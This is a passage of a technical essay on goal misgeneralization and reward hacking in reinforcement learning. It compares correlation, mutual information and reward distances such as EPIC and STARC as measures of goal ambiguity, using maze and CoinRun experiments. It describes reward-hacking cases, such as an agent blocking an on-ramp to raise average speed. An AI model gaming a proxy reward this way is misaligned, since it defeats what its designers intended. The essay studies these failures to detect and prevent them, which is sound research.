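Perhaps the thresholds differ because following the proxy loses more reward in some environments than in others. The expected training regret $\rho$ from the previous section combines the fraction with the amount of reward lost, so the thresholds might match if we expressed them in terms of $\rho$.

At $\alpha=0.01$, $\rho$ is a little under 0.01 in both Cheese in the Corner and Cheese on a Dish, but agents misgeneralized only in the first. The values are similar because each mistake loses nearly the full reward in both environments, except when the mouse happens to pass the cheese on its way or the level is unsolvable. In Cheese in the Corner, a mouse that waits in the corner gets nothing on a distinguishing level. In Cheese on a Dish, reaching the dish ends the episode, so a mouse that goes there first also gets nothing.

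CoinRun further weakens the explanation based on lost reward. If an agent that runs right still collects 59% of randomly placed coins, as in the test by Armstrong and colleagues, it loses about 41% of the reward on levels with randomly placed coins. When these make up 2% of training levels, $\rho$ is only about 0.008. That is no more than in Cheese in the Corner at 1%, yet it was enough for a great improvement.

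Keys and Chests is the one environment where the amount of reward lost by pursuing the proxy might well be part of the explanation, since a detour for spare keys often loses little. But this proxy also gives reward more often than the intended goal, because the mouse has to pick up a key before it can open any chest, and frequent reward may make a proxy easier to learn. Either a small loss or an easily learned proxy would raise the threshold, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

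### Does the number of distinguishing levels matter more than the fraction?

A network might need a certain number of distinguishing levels, regardless of how many other levels it sees. A fraction of 1% gives 10 such levels out of 1,000 but 10,000 out of a million. Abdel Sadek and colleagues ran 256 copies of the environment in parallel and drew a new batch of levels after every 128 steps. Assuming one level per copy and batch, 200 million steps would use about 1.56 million levels, of which about 15,600 are distinguishing at $\alpha=0.01$. That was enough in Cheese on a Dish but not in Cheese in the Corner, so the two environments don't share a threshold for the number of distinguishing levels either.

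In CoinRun, the number may have been smaller still. Koch and colleagues trained on a fixed set of 100,000 levels, so if each level kept its coin in the same place throughout, 2% would be only 2,000 distinct levels. The agent returned to levels, averaging 2,000 steps on each over all of training, but nobody has worked out how much a repeated level helps compared with a new one.

Within a single environment, the number of distinguishing levels an agent has encountered looks like a more promising predictor than the fraction. Abdel Sadek and colleagues extended training in Cheese on a Dish to 1.5 billion steps, with three seeds. At $\alpha=0.001$, the agents were still misgeneralizing after 200 million steps and then gradually stopped. The fraction hadn't changed, but the number of distinguishing levels they had encountered rose from about 1,600 to as many as 11,700 by the end.

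For smaller values of $\alpha$, the extra training had diminishing returns, and agents still misgeneralized after 1.5 billion steps. This doesn't establish that the fraction itself matters, because at $\alpha=0.0001$ the entire run contains only about 1,200 distinguishing levels. That is fewer than the agents at $\alpha=0.001$ had met when they were still misgeneralizing, so we would expect the same failure if only the number of distinguishing levels mattered. Separating the two explanations would require training at $\alpha=0.0001$ for roughly 15 billion steps, so that the agents met as many distinguishing levels as they did at $\alpha=0.001$.

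Elliott and colleagues' inequality also suggests that the number of examples matters, because more episodes can make up for a smaller fraction. Cutting $\alpha$ to a tenth of its value should require somewhat more than ten times as much training. But a longer run also gives the agent more practice at everything, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues attribute their result to a lower tolerance $\varepsilon$ rather than to the number of examples. Three seeds in one environment aren't enough to tell which interpretation is right.

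### Are some proxies easier to learn?

The clearest evidence on how easily the network can pick up the proxy comes from Cheese on a Dish. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used six copies of the dish grid in the main experiments to get a clearer case of misgeneralization. With only one copy, which made the cheese and the dish equally prominent, domain randomization was fairly robust even at small $\alpha$.

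Changing the number of copies doesn't affect the number of distinguishing levels or how much reward the agent loses by going to the dish. Ease of learning is the only explanation anyone has tested while holding the others fixed, and it clearly makes a difference. The 1% threshold for Cheese on a Dish is therefore specific to the version with six copies, and nobody could have worked it out from the list of levels alone, even a complete one.

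The same explanation might account for the gap between the two cheese environments. The corner never moves, so a mouse can learn to go up and left without looking for anything, whereas the dish is in a new place in every level. Koch and colleagues suggest something similar for CoinRun and their own maze with the cheese in the corner, where they think the network learns the proxy rather than the goal because the proxy is simple in terms of actions.

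I find the CoinRun result hard to square with this.

"Move right" is about as simple as a proxy can be, yet placing the coin randomly 2% of the time did much to correct it. The comparison isn't fair, though, because the CoinRun agents learned from images instead of grids, revisited the same levels and trained with a learning rate ten times as high. Any of these differences could have lowered the threshold.

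A more direct test would measure how easy each goal is to learn. It would train some agents on the intended reward and others on the proxy reward, using levels that separate the two, and compare how many steps they need. If ease of learning explains the thresholds, the proxy should save the most steps relative to the intended goal in the environments where agents needed the most distinguishing levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used their proxy rewards only to evaluate agents, so they didn't make this comparison.

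## What do correlation and mutual information between rewards capture?

Counting distinguishing levels requires a designer to find the best policies for both goals on every level, which is hard outside small mazes. Correlation and mutual information are easier to estimate. The designer lets some agent act, scores its behaviour under the intended reward and under the suspected proxy, and checks how closely the scores agree. Measuring this agreement fits a common account of goal misgeneralization. Langosco and colleagues list, among the preconditions for misgeneralization, a proxy that correlates with the intended objective on the training distribution but diverges from it at test time. They add that such a proxy is by no means sufficient, because the agent may still learn the intended objective.

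The base policy is the policy that generates the behaviour. Both statistics depend heavily on it, so a set of levels has a correlation only relative to a given base policy.

### Scoring the fork under both goals

Write $R$ for the intended reward and $\tilde R$ for the proxy reward. Their Pearson correlation is

$$r=\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(R-\mathbb{E}[R])(\tilde R-\mathbb{E}[\tilde R])\big]}{\sigma_R\,\sigma_{\tilde R}},$$

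where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. It is 1 if the rewards rise and fall in exact proportion, 0 if they have no linear relationship, and −1 if one falls in proportion as the other rises. Mutual information is the average amount, in bits, that learning one reward reduces uncertainty about the other:

$$I(R;\tilde R)=\sum_{x,y}p(x,y)\log_2\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}.$$

Neither statistic changes if the designer writes a reward of 10 for the coin instead of 1.

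Suppose a base policy in the forked corridor picks an end at random. The two rewards agree when the coin is on the right and disagree when it is on the left. If the coin is on the left in a share $\alpha$ of levels, then

$$r=1-2\alpha,\qquad I=1+\alpha\log_2\alpha+(1-\alpha)\log_2(1-\alpha).$$

| Share of levels with the coin on the left ($\alpha$) | Correlation | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|
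| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.02 | 0.96 | 0.859 |
| 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.531 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | 1 |

Correlation falls steadily as $\alpha$ rises, but mutual information falls and then climbs back. At $\alpha=1$ the coin is always on the left, so going right always misses it and the levels separate the goals completely. Mutual information is still one bit, the same as when the coin is always on the right, because it measures how well one reward predicts the other, and a proxy reward given exactly when the true reward is not predicts it perfectly. A designer who knew only the mutual information therefore couldn't tell whether a training distribution was completely ambiguous or completely clear, though this matters little when levels that distinguish the goals are rare.

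Mutual information also doesn't depend on how much reward a mistake loses. In the variant where the 20 exceptional levels have a silver coin on the right, mutual information is 0.929 bits whether that coin is worth 0.9 or 0.1. Correlation depends on the coin's value, but only weakly. With a silver coin worth 0.9, following the proxy loses a tenth as much reward as when the right branch is empty, yet the correlation rises only from 0.96 to 0.98. It rises so little because the random policy sometimes goes left on those levels and collects a gold coin that the proxy doesn't reward. This counts as disagreement, although an agent that always goes right would never encounter it.

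### The same levels under other policies

Suppose the base policy favors the right instead of choosing at random. The following table uses the same levels throughout, with $\alpha = 0.02$.

| How often the base policy goes right | Correlation | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.96 | 0.859 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.376 |
| 99% | 0.56 | 0.051 |
| 100% | undefined | 0 |

A policy that always goes right gets a proxy reward of 1 every time. The standard deviation of the proxy reward is then 0, so the correlation formula divides 0 by 0. Mutual information is 0 because a constant has no uncertainty. If a designer tracked either statistic while an agent settled into going right, the goals would seem less and less related, even though the levels had not changed.

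An agent that always goes to the coin causes the same problem, because its intended reward is constant. If one agent goes right and another goes to the coin, each with random lapses in 2% of episodes, the correlation is 0.69 for both. The two agents have the same correlation and mutual information at every lapse rate, because swapping the goals swaps $R$ and $\tilde R$, and both statistics are symmetric. So neither statistic, computed on a trained agent, can show which of the two goals the agent learned.

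A base policy with varied behaviour avoids this problem. A random policy is one option, but in a large maze it may hardly ever reach the cheese or the corner, which leaves very little reward to correlate.

The designer also has to choose whether to correlate rewards over whole episodes or over state-action pairs (a situation together with what the agent did in it). This makes no difference in the fork, where each episode has a single decision. If a corridor of 99 steps with no reward under either goal is added before the random choice, the correlation over episodes stays the same. But over state-action pairs, if every step has equal weight, both rewards are 0 in at least 99% of the data. These shared zeros hide disagreement by raising the correlation from 0.80 to 0.90 at $\alpha=0.1$, and from −1 to about −0.005 at $\alpha=1$.

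Correlation also depends on when rewards arrive. If the proxy gives a reward at the turn and the coin gives one a step later, the step-by-step correlation is close to 0 even when the coin is always on the right. Some distances built on correlation try to remove this kind of difference first.

Averaging the rewards on each level and correlating the averages across levels works even worse here. Any policy that ignores the coin has the same average proxy reward on every level, so the correlation is undefined.

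### Correlated proxies

Most work on correlation between rewards comes from research on reward hacking, where the proxy is the designer's own flawed reward. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, call $\tilde R$ an $r$-correlated proxy if

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu_{\text{base}}}\left[\frac{\tilde R(s,a)-J(\pi_{\text{base}},\tilde R)}{\sigma_{\tilde R}}\cdot\frac{R(s,a)-J(\pi_{\text{base}},R)}{\sigma_R}\right]=r>0.$$

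This is the Pearson correlation over state-action pairs, weighted by the occupancy measure $\mu_{\text{base}}$, which is the discounted share of time the base policy spends in each pair. $J$ is the return, scaled to equal the average reward under those weights. The proxy is hackable if some policy that is optimal for it earns less true reward than the base policy does.

Laidlaw and colleagues argue that designers picture a range of ordinary behaviour and choose a reward that works within it. In one of their examples, a few autonomous cars share a simulated highway with human drivers. The true goal is short commutes, and the proxy is average speed. Under ordinary human driving, higher speeds correlate with shorter commutes. But an agent that optimizes average speed learns to block the on-ramp, so highway traffic flows freely while the cars on the ramp wait indefinitely.

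*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave an earlier and much stricter definition, under which a proxy is unhackable only if no change of policy can raise the proxy return while lowering the true return. In its example, a robot chooses which of three rooms to clean. If the true rewards for the attic, bedroom and kitchen are 1, 1 and 1, a proxy of 1, 1 and 0 is unhackable. If the true rewards are 1, 1.5 and 3, a proxy of 1, 1 and 1 is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom above cleaning the kitchen alone, which has a higher true return.

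Skalse and colleagues don't compute correlations for the robot. If the base policy cleans each room with probability one half, the correlation is 0.82 for the unhackable pair and 0.91 for the hackable pair, so a proxy with a higher correlation isn't necessarily safer in their sense.

The robot example also shows how much correlation can differ from the definition of ambiguity that Friedl and colleagues use, which requires two goals to have the same best policies. In the hackable pair, cleaning all three rooms is the only best policy for both rewards, so an optimal agent's behavior doesn't reveal which one it is pursuing. Yet the correlation between these rewards is only 0.91, lower than the 0.96 in the fork with 20 left-hand coins, where the best policies differ.

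### A bound on the true reward

Laidlaw and colleagues prove that, for any policy $\pi$ that stays within the state-action pairs the base policy sometimes visits,

$$\frac{J(\pi,R)-J(\pi_{\text{base}},R)}{\sigma_R}\ge\frac1r\left(\frac{J(\pi,\tilde R)-J(\pi_{\text{base}},\tilde R)}{\sigma_{\tilde R}}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2(\mu_\pi\|\mu_{\text{base}})}\right).$$

The left side is the gain in true reward over the base policy, in standard deviations. The first term in the brackets is the gain in proxy reward, which the designer can measure. The second term is a penalty with two ingredients. One is $1-r^2$, the share of the variance in one reward that a linear fit to the other leaves unexplained. The other is the chi-squared divergence,

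$$\chi^2(\mu_\pi\|\mu_{\text{base}})=\mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}\left[\frac{\mu_\pi(s,a)}{\mu_{\text{base}}(s,a)}-1\right],$$

which is 0 if the two policies visit everything equally often and grows quickly if $\pi$ spends much of its time where the base policy rarely went.

In the fork with $\alpha=0.02$, an agent that always goes right makes right turns twice as often as the random base policy, so the divergence is 1. Its proxy return rises from 0.5 to 1, which is one standard deviation. The bound therefore guarantees that its true return rises by at least $(1-0.28)/0.96=0.75$ standard deviations, to at least 0.875. The actual true return is 0.98.

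Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, derive a different bound. With $\tilde\Delta$ for the proxy gain in standard deviations, it reads

$$\frac{J(\pi,R)-J(\pi_{\text{base}},R)}{\sigma_R}\ge r\tilde\Delta-\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi\|\mu_{\text{base}})-\tilde\Delta^2}.$$

In the fork the second term vanishes, and the bound gives the true return of 0.98 exactly.

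Laidlaw and colleagues used their bound to design a training method that penalizes divergence from the base policy. They tested it in five environments, including traffic, pandemic and insulin simulators and a language model trained on a learned reward. In all five, the proxy and true rewards correlated positively under the base policy, but optimizing the proxy without a penalty gave a lower true reward than the base policy. In the traffic simulator, the median true reward over five seeds fell from −2,280 under the base policy to −57,380 without a penalty. With the chi-squared penalty on state-action pairs, it was −1,150, close to the −930 of an agent trained on the true reward.

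The −1,150 is for the penalty strength that did best on the true reward, out of those Laidlaw and colleagues tried. Liu and colleagues object that nobody could choose it this way in practice, because the true reward is unknown. Their own method guards against the worst reward function that has a correlation of $r$ with the proxy, but they had to pick $r$ as well. They searched over several values, chose ones ranging from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for insulin, and write that there is no principled way to choose. So $r$ in this work is partly a tuned setting and not always a measurement.

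In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) correct a flawed reward by asking for preferences between the behaviour of an agent trained on it and that of a reference policy. Under strong assumptions, including noiseless preferences, they prove that once the agent's policy stops changing between rounds, it does at least as well as the reference policy. The repaired reward is then unhackable under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition. The proof uses only the comparison with the reference policy, not the size of the correlation.

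### Reward hacking despite positive correlation

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, asked whether reward hacking happens only when the proxy reward poorly matches the true reward. They built nine flawed proxies for four environments: traffic control, pandemic response, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid. In five of the nine cases, the true reward dropped as agents became more capable.

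They measured correlation under two base policies from the same training run: a checkpoint from the first 1% of training and the checkpoint with the highest proxy reward. They computed each correlation from 30 rollouts. The trained checkpoints had lower correlations than the early ones, but these were still high. Reward hacking occurred despite clear positive correlation. Only one case had a negative correlation, a traffic task that used average speed as the proxy for commute time.

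Correlation still had some value as a warning. Pan and colleagues report that the most highly correlated pairs showed no reward hacking and that the negatively correlated pair showed the most. With so few cases, this is only suggestive. The estimates may also be rough. If each rollout supplies one data point, a measured correlation of 0.8 has a 95% interval from about 0.6 to 0.9. In the fork, there is a 55% chance that 30 random episodes at $\alpha=0.02$ would include no left-hand coin, in which case the measured correlation would be exactly 1.

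The traffic task also shows how much the base policy can matter outside a toy example. Pan and colleagues used agents in training as their base policy and found a negative correlation between speed and the true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues used a model of human driving, in a simulator from the same line of work, and found a positive correlation. The different base policies are probably the main reason the results differ, although the two groups may also have differed in what they counted as a data point.

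Even with a fixed base policy, correlation doesn't determine what happens under optimization. It summarizes typical behaviour, so two proxies with the same $r$ can differ greatly in their extreme discrepancies from the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the outcome depends critically on the tail of the discrepancy between goal and measure, meaning how often extreme discrepancies occur. With long tails, pushing the measure further can harm the goal. Their analysis and other early ones assumed that the discrepancy is independent of the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, drop this assumption. They find that dependence doesn't change the kind of effect when the goal and the discrepancy both have light tails, and they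 give an example with a heavy-tailed discrepancy in which over-optimization occurs.

### When the reward is right

These studies concern agents that optimize a wrong reward, and some of their conclusions don't apply to goal misgeneralization, where the training reward is right.

An agent rewarded for average speed gets more reward by blocking the on-ramp, so optimization drives it towards states where the correlation breaks down. An agent trained on the correct reward loses reward whenever it follows a proxy into such a state, so training works at least weakly against the proxy. Pan and colleagues' results are therefore no evidence that training on a correct reward will break a good correlation. The correlation breaks after training, when the levels change.

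A high correlation is good news for someone who must optimize a flawed reward, because it means the flawed reward is a decent substitute for the intended one. But for someone worried about goal ambiguity, a high correlation in training is a warning sign, because an agent that learned the proxy would have done about as well as one that learned the intended goal. In the fork, the random policy's correlation is 0.96 in training and would be 0 in deployment if half of the coins were on the left. This drop makes the proxy dangerous, and it can't be detected from the training correlation alone.

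The bounds also apply to deployment, because their proofs compare average rewards under two distributions of state-action pairs and don't require both to come from the same levels. One can therefore replace $\mu_\pi$ with the distribution of state-action pairs the agent visits in deployment. During training, the random base policy turned right with the coin on the left in 1% of episodes. An agent that always goes right would do so in half of the deployment episodes, 50 times as often. This shift raises the divergence from 1 to 24.5 and lowers the return guaranteed by Liu and colleagues' bound from 0.98 to 0.30. The agent would actually get 0.5, no better than choosing at random.

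If no training level had a coin on the left, the correlation would be 1. But the agent would then meet situations in deployment that the base policy never visited, so the divergence would be infinite and neither bound would guarantee anything. Liu and colleagues note that in their setting, too, the correlation does not constrain the reward where the base policy never goes, so the reward there can be arbitrarily bad.

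The designer also knows more here than in reward hacking, where the true reward is hidden and $r$ is therefore a guess. Because the designer has the intended reward, they can compute $r$ for any proxy under any base policy, without a search like the one Liu and colleagues ran. But as with the distinguishing fraction, someone has to name the proxy first.

### Does either statistic predict the learned goal?

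The maze experiments by Abdel Sadek and colleagues give some reason to doubt that correlation alone predicts misgeneralization. The proxy reward was 1 for the first visit to the corner in Cheese in the Corner and 1 for collecting the dish in Cheese on a Dish. If a base policy rarely reaches anything and finds the cheese about as often as the proxy's target, the correlation over episodes is roughly $1-\alpha$ in both mazes, or about 0.99 when 1% of levels are distinguishing. At that fraction, agents misgeneralized in Cheese in the Corner but not in Cheese on a Dish.

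Nobody appears to have tested whether mutual information between rewards predicts goal misgeneralization. The closest work applies mutual information to other pairs of variables. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) calculates how much information an environment's optimal policy gives about the environment. The result is $n\log_2 m$ bits when there are $m^n$ possible policies, all equally informative, and almost every environment has exactly one optimal policy.

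*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) comes nearer, with the mutual information between an agent's goal $G$ and its trajectory $\xi$, the record of what it did. The uncertainty about the goal that remains after watching the agent from a starting state $s$ has two parts:

$$H(G\mid\xi,s)=H(G\mid Z,s)+H(Z\mid\xi,s),$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits, and $Z$ is the behaviour that the goal produces. The first part is what remains because different goals produce the same behaviour, and the second is what remains because different behaviours can leave the same record.

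Suppose an agent in the fork is equally likely to want the coin or the right-hand end, and never makes a mistake. With the coin on the right, both goals lead to the same turn, so a full bit of uncertainty remains, all of it in the first part. With the coin on the left, the turn reveals the goal. One episode so reveals $\alpha$ bits on average, which is 0.02 in the original fork and 1 if the coin is always on the left. Unlike the mutual information between the rewards, this quantity rises with $\alpha$ over the whole range. However, it measures what an observer could learn about an agent that already has a goal, not which goal training will produce.

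Abdel Sadek and colleagues gave the network extra copies of the dish grid, which made misgeneralization more likely. The copies don't change the correlation or the mutual information under a fixed random policy, so neither can explain the effect. Early checkpoints of the networks might behave differently, for instance by bumping into the dish more often when it is more prominent. An informative test would measure the correlation under those checkpoints, which requires no new environments. If the correlation tracked the later misgeneralization rate, its dependence on the base policy would be useful.

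## Can a distance between reward functions serve as the measure?

Several groups have built distances between reward functions that, unlike plain correlation, ignore harmless differences such as a reward arriving one step later. The groups meant these distances for checking a reward learned from data against the true one, but a designer can also use them to compare the intended goal with a suspected proxy. A small distance on the training levels indicates high ambiguity.

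### Potential shaping

Suppose each branch of the forked corridor is two steps long. One reward function gives 1 for stepping onto the coin. Another gives its reward a step earlier, for turning into the branch with the coin. They never reward the same step, yet the best policy for both is to turn towards the coin.

The two differ by potential shaping. To shape a reward function, one gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and defines

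$$R'(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s).$$

On each step, the agent gains the discounted potential of the state it enters and loses the potential of the state it leaves. In the fork, suppose the state just inside the branch with the coin has a potential of 1 and every other state has a potential of 0. The agent then earns $\gamma$ instead of 0 for turning into that branch, and $1-1=0$ instead of 1 for stepping onto the coin.

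Over an episode, the potentials cancel except for $\gamma^{T}\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$. The first term approaches zero as the episode gets longer, and the second depends only on where the agent started, so shaping can't change which policies are best. In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) call two reward functions equivalent if one is a positive multiple of the other plus potential shaping. In Amin and Singh's terms, the difference between two such functions is purely representational.

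Rescaling a reward function doesn't change its correlation with another, but shaping can. Correlating whole-episode returns doesn't fix this when episodes can start in different states, because the shaping potential of the starting state, $\Phi(s_0)$, then varies and can outweigh all other variation in the returns. In a simulation of a mass moving on a line, Gleave and colleagues found that correlating returns put two equivalent reward functions 0.56 apart on a scale from 0 to 1.

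### How EPIC works

Their own distance, Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison or EPIC, put the same pair less than 0.001 apart. It takes three steps. The first, canonicalization, replaces each reward function with a standard version:

$$C(R)(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S')-R(s,A,S')-\gamma R(S,A,S')\big].$$

Here $S$ and $S'$ are random states, drawn independently, and $A$ is a random action. Raising the potential of $s$ lowers both the reward for leaving $s$ and the average reward for leaving $s` by the same amount, so subtracting the average cancels the change. The term for $s'$ works the same way, and the last term removes any constant.

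The second step correlates the two canonical rewards over a coverage distribution, a chosen distribution of transitions (a state, an action and the next state). In practice it usually comes from running some base policy. The third step turns the correlation $\rho$ into a distance:

$$D_{\text{EPIC}}=\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}.$$

This is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites.

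The distance between two rewards can be positive even when training doesn't separate the goals. Gleave and colleagues compare two rewards, Path and Cliff, on a three-by-three grid. If the agent always moves where it intends, both have the same optimal policy. If it sometimes slips, the best policy for Cliff takes a detour that loses 1 unit of reward to avoid a drop that loses 4. The EPIC distance between the two rewards is 0.27, even though an agent trained only on the non-slippery grid could have learned either goal.

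EPIC comes with a guarantee. Let $\pi_A^*$ and $\pi_B^*$ be optimal for $R_A$ and $R_B$, and write $G_{R_A}$ for the return under $R_A$. Then

$$G_{R_A}(\pi_A^*)-G_{R_A}(\pi_B^*)\le\frac{16K\,\lVert R_A\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\,D_{\text{EPIC}}(R_A,R_B),$$

where $K$ is large if either policy often makes transitions that are rare in the coverage distribution. The bound is loose. For the single choice in the original fork, with $\alpha=0.02$, a random base policy and $\gamma$ set to 0, it allows a regret of $16\times2\times0.71\times0.14\approx3.2$. The most an agent can lose there is 1, and going right loses 0.02.

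### What the distance predicted

Gleave and colleagues tested EPIC in PointMaze, where a point mass must get around a wall to reach a goal. They learned four reward functions by different methods and measured each one's distance from the true reward. They then trained agents on each learned reward, both in the original maze and in a second maze with the wall moved. The returns below are under the true reward, averaged over nine seeds, and the distances use a random base policy.

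| Reward the agents trained on | EPIC distance | Return, original maze | Return, moved wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Learned from reward labels | 0.036 | −5.47 | −6.30 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.069 | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| Learned from demonstrations (states only) | 0.572 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Learned from demonstrations (states and actions) | 0.776 | −30.7 | −29.0 |

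The distance clearly separated the two good rewards from the two bad ones, even in the maze that wasn't used to learn them. But there were only four learned rewards, and they fell into two clusters, so the result can't establish much about intermediate distances.

Also, only the reward functions were carried over from the original maze to the new one. Agents trained in the new maze from scratch, and those from the original maze would have run straight into the wall. So EPIC predicted what a new agent does when it trains on a given reward in a new environment, whereas goal misgeneralization concerns an agent that has finished training before it enters the new environment.

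*Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues, 2023) gives a reason to be cautious about thresholds. The researchers used image-and-text models of four sizes to reward a simulated humanoid for kneeling. The EPIC distance from human labels fell smoothly as the models grew, but the success rate over two seeds was 0% for the three smaller models and 100% for the largest.

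### From EPIC to STARC

Because EPIC draws $S$ and $S'$ independently, it evaluates rewards on impossible transitions, such as a robot teleporting across a room. A learned reward can have almost any value there. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) therefore introduces DARD, a distance that draws the next states from a model of the environment. DARD did better on learned rewards. In a simulated robot-arm task, EPIC put a reward learned from preferences closer to the true reward (0.165) than one learned by regression (0.182), although agents trained on the preference reward had a return of 32.8 and those trained on the regression reward had 82.3. DARD ordered the two correctly, with distances of 0.064 for preferences and 0.050 for regression. But it assumes that the dynamics stay the same in deployment, and the paper proves no bound on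 regret.

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, define a family of distances that use the dynamics and do have such bounds. Their canonicalization removes potential shaping and also any difference that averages out over the possible next states. If an action leads to two states with equal probability, for example, rewards of 0 and 2 for reaching them are equivalent to 1 and 1. One version is

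$$c(R)(s,a,s')=\mathbb{E}_{S'\sim\tau(s,a)}\big[R(s,a,S')-V^{\pi}(s)+\gamma V^{\pi}(S')\big],$$

where $\tau(s,a)$ is the distribution of next states and $V^{\pi}(s)$ is the return that a fixed policy $\pi$, such as a random one, can expect from $s$. The canonical reward of an action is thus how much better or worse it is than simply following $\pi$. The next step divides each canonical reward by its overall size, so that scale doesn't matter, and the last takes an ordinary distance between the two results. This distance is 0 exactly when the two rewards rank all policies in the same order.

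Two goals at distance 0 on the training levels therefore share their best policies, which makes them ambiguous in Friedl and colleagues' sense. But ambiguous goals are not always at distance 0, because goals with the same best policies can still rank the worse ones differently.

Write $J_1$ and $J_2$ for the returns under $R_1$ and $R_2$. Skalse and colleagues prove that if $R_2$ ranks $\pi_2$ at least as high as $\pi_1$, then

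$$J_1(\pi_1)-J_1(\pi_2)\le U\Big(\max_{\pi}J_1(\pi)-\min_{\pi}J_1(\pi)\Big)\,d(R_1,R_2),$$

with a constant $U$ that is the same for all reward functions in a given environment. They also prove a lower bound of the same form with a smaller constant: some such pair of policies always loses at least that much. A small distance is thus both necessary and sufficient for a small worst-case regret.

Skalse and colleagues object that EPIC has neither property. Its bound scales with the size of the numbers in the reward function, whereas theirs scales with the range between the best and worst achievable returns. A reward function can contain huge numbers that barely affect that range, and EPIC's bound would then hold even if an agent lost nearly all of the range. They prove that no constant $U$ can fix this. In EPIC's defence, Gleave and colleagues wanted a distance that works when the dynamics are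 unknown. They point out that no distance can give a lower bound in every environment, because in some environments actions make no difference. But a designer measuring ambiguity can at least sample from the dynamics of the training levels, which is all that the version of STARC above requires.

Skalse and colleagues compared the distances on 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments with 32 states and 4 actions. When all three distances used the same way of measuring size and distance, the correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for STARC. With one alternative choice, the correlation for EPIC's canonicalization fell to 0.052. Every state was equally likely to be the starting state, so the experiment didn't test what happens when the states that separate two rewards are rare.

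Estimates in larger environments can be poor. In a continuous robot-arm task, Skalse and colleagues estimated a distance of 0.90 between two equivalent rewards and 1.71 between exact opposites. The order was right, but a designer couldn't have recognized complete ambiguity from 0.90. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos, 2025) adds that STARC needs value estimates, which can take about as much computation as training a policy. It also shows that EPIC becomes unstable when the sample omits many transitions. In a simulation with eight states, a canonical reward that should have stayed constant had a standard deviation of 2.84 with a third of the transitions missing and 7.36 with about three-quarters missing. The paper's own variant of EPIC was more stable.

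### Comparing training levels with deployment levels

Most of these estimation problems disappear in the fork. Rocamonde and colleagues show that when a reward depends only on the state the agent reaches, canonicalization just subtracts a constant. EPIC then needs nothing but the ordinary correlation, which for a random policy in the fork is $1-2\alpha$. The distance between "reach the coin" and "go right" is therefore

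$$D_{\text{EPIC}}=\sqrt{\frac{1-(1-2\alpha)}{2}}=\sqrt{\alpha},$$

or 0.14 when 2% of the training levels have the coin on the left. If the coverage distribution comes from deployment levels instead, the distance is $\sqrt{\beta}$, where $\beta$ is the share of those levels with the coin on the left.

| Coin on the left in training | Coin on the left in deployment | Training distance | Deployment distance | Gap |
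|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0 |
| 2% | 50% | 0.14 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| 2% | 98% | 0.14 | 0.99 | 0.85 |
| 50% | 98% | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.28 |

The gap between the training and deployment distances is more informative than either distance alone. This is an inference from how the distances work, as nobody appears to have proposed the gap as a measure of goal ambiguity. As with correlation, a close match in training is harmful only if it fails to hold in deployment. If the deployment distance is large, the lower bound for STARC implies that the proxy favours some policy that is much worse by the intended goal, although the agent may not have learned that policy. A designer should still look at both distances, since a gap of 0.28 could also come from 0 in training and 0.28 in deployment, where training doesn't penalize the proxy.

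The closest precedent is Mirage, a reward that Gleave and colleagues designed to defeat their own method, the EPIC distance. Mirage is identical to the true PointMaze reward except near one out-of-the-way spot, where it is higher than at the real goal. Its EPIC distance from the true reward was 0.00005 with an expert's behaviour as coverage, 0.017 with random behaviour, and 0.397 with a mixture of the two, which got around the wall and then strayed. Agents trained on Mirage did about as badly as those trained on the worst learned reward. Gleave and colleagues conclude that coverage should be broad, which is good advice for checking a reward function. A measure of ambiguity, however, should use coverage as narrow as the training itself, because broad coverage includes situations that training left out and so would hide the ambiguity.

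Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, found a similar pattern with a learned proxy. They trained a reward model for a robot that feeds a person with a spoon. In nearly all the examples, the spoon approached from in front of the face, where the signed distance to the mouth and the absolute distance agree. The learned reward relied on the signed distance. It predicted 97.6% of held-out preferences correctly, but a robot that optimized it moved the spoon towards the back of the head and succeeded in 60% of trials, compared with 99% for a robot that optimized the true reward. Here the robot left the familiar situations because its reward was faulty, not because the levels changed.

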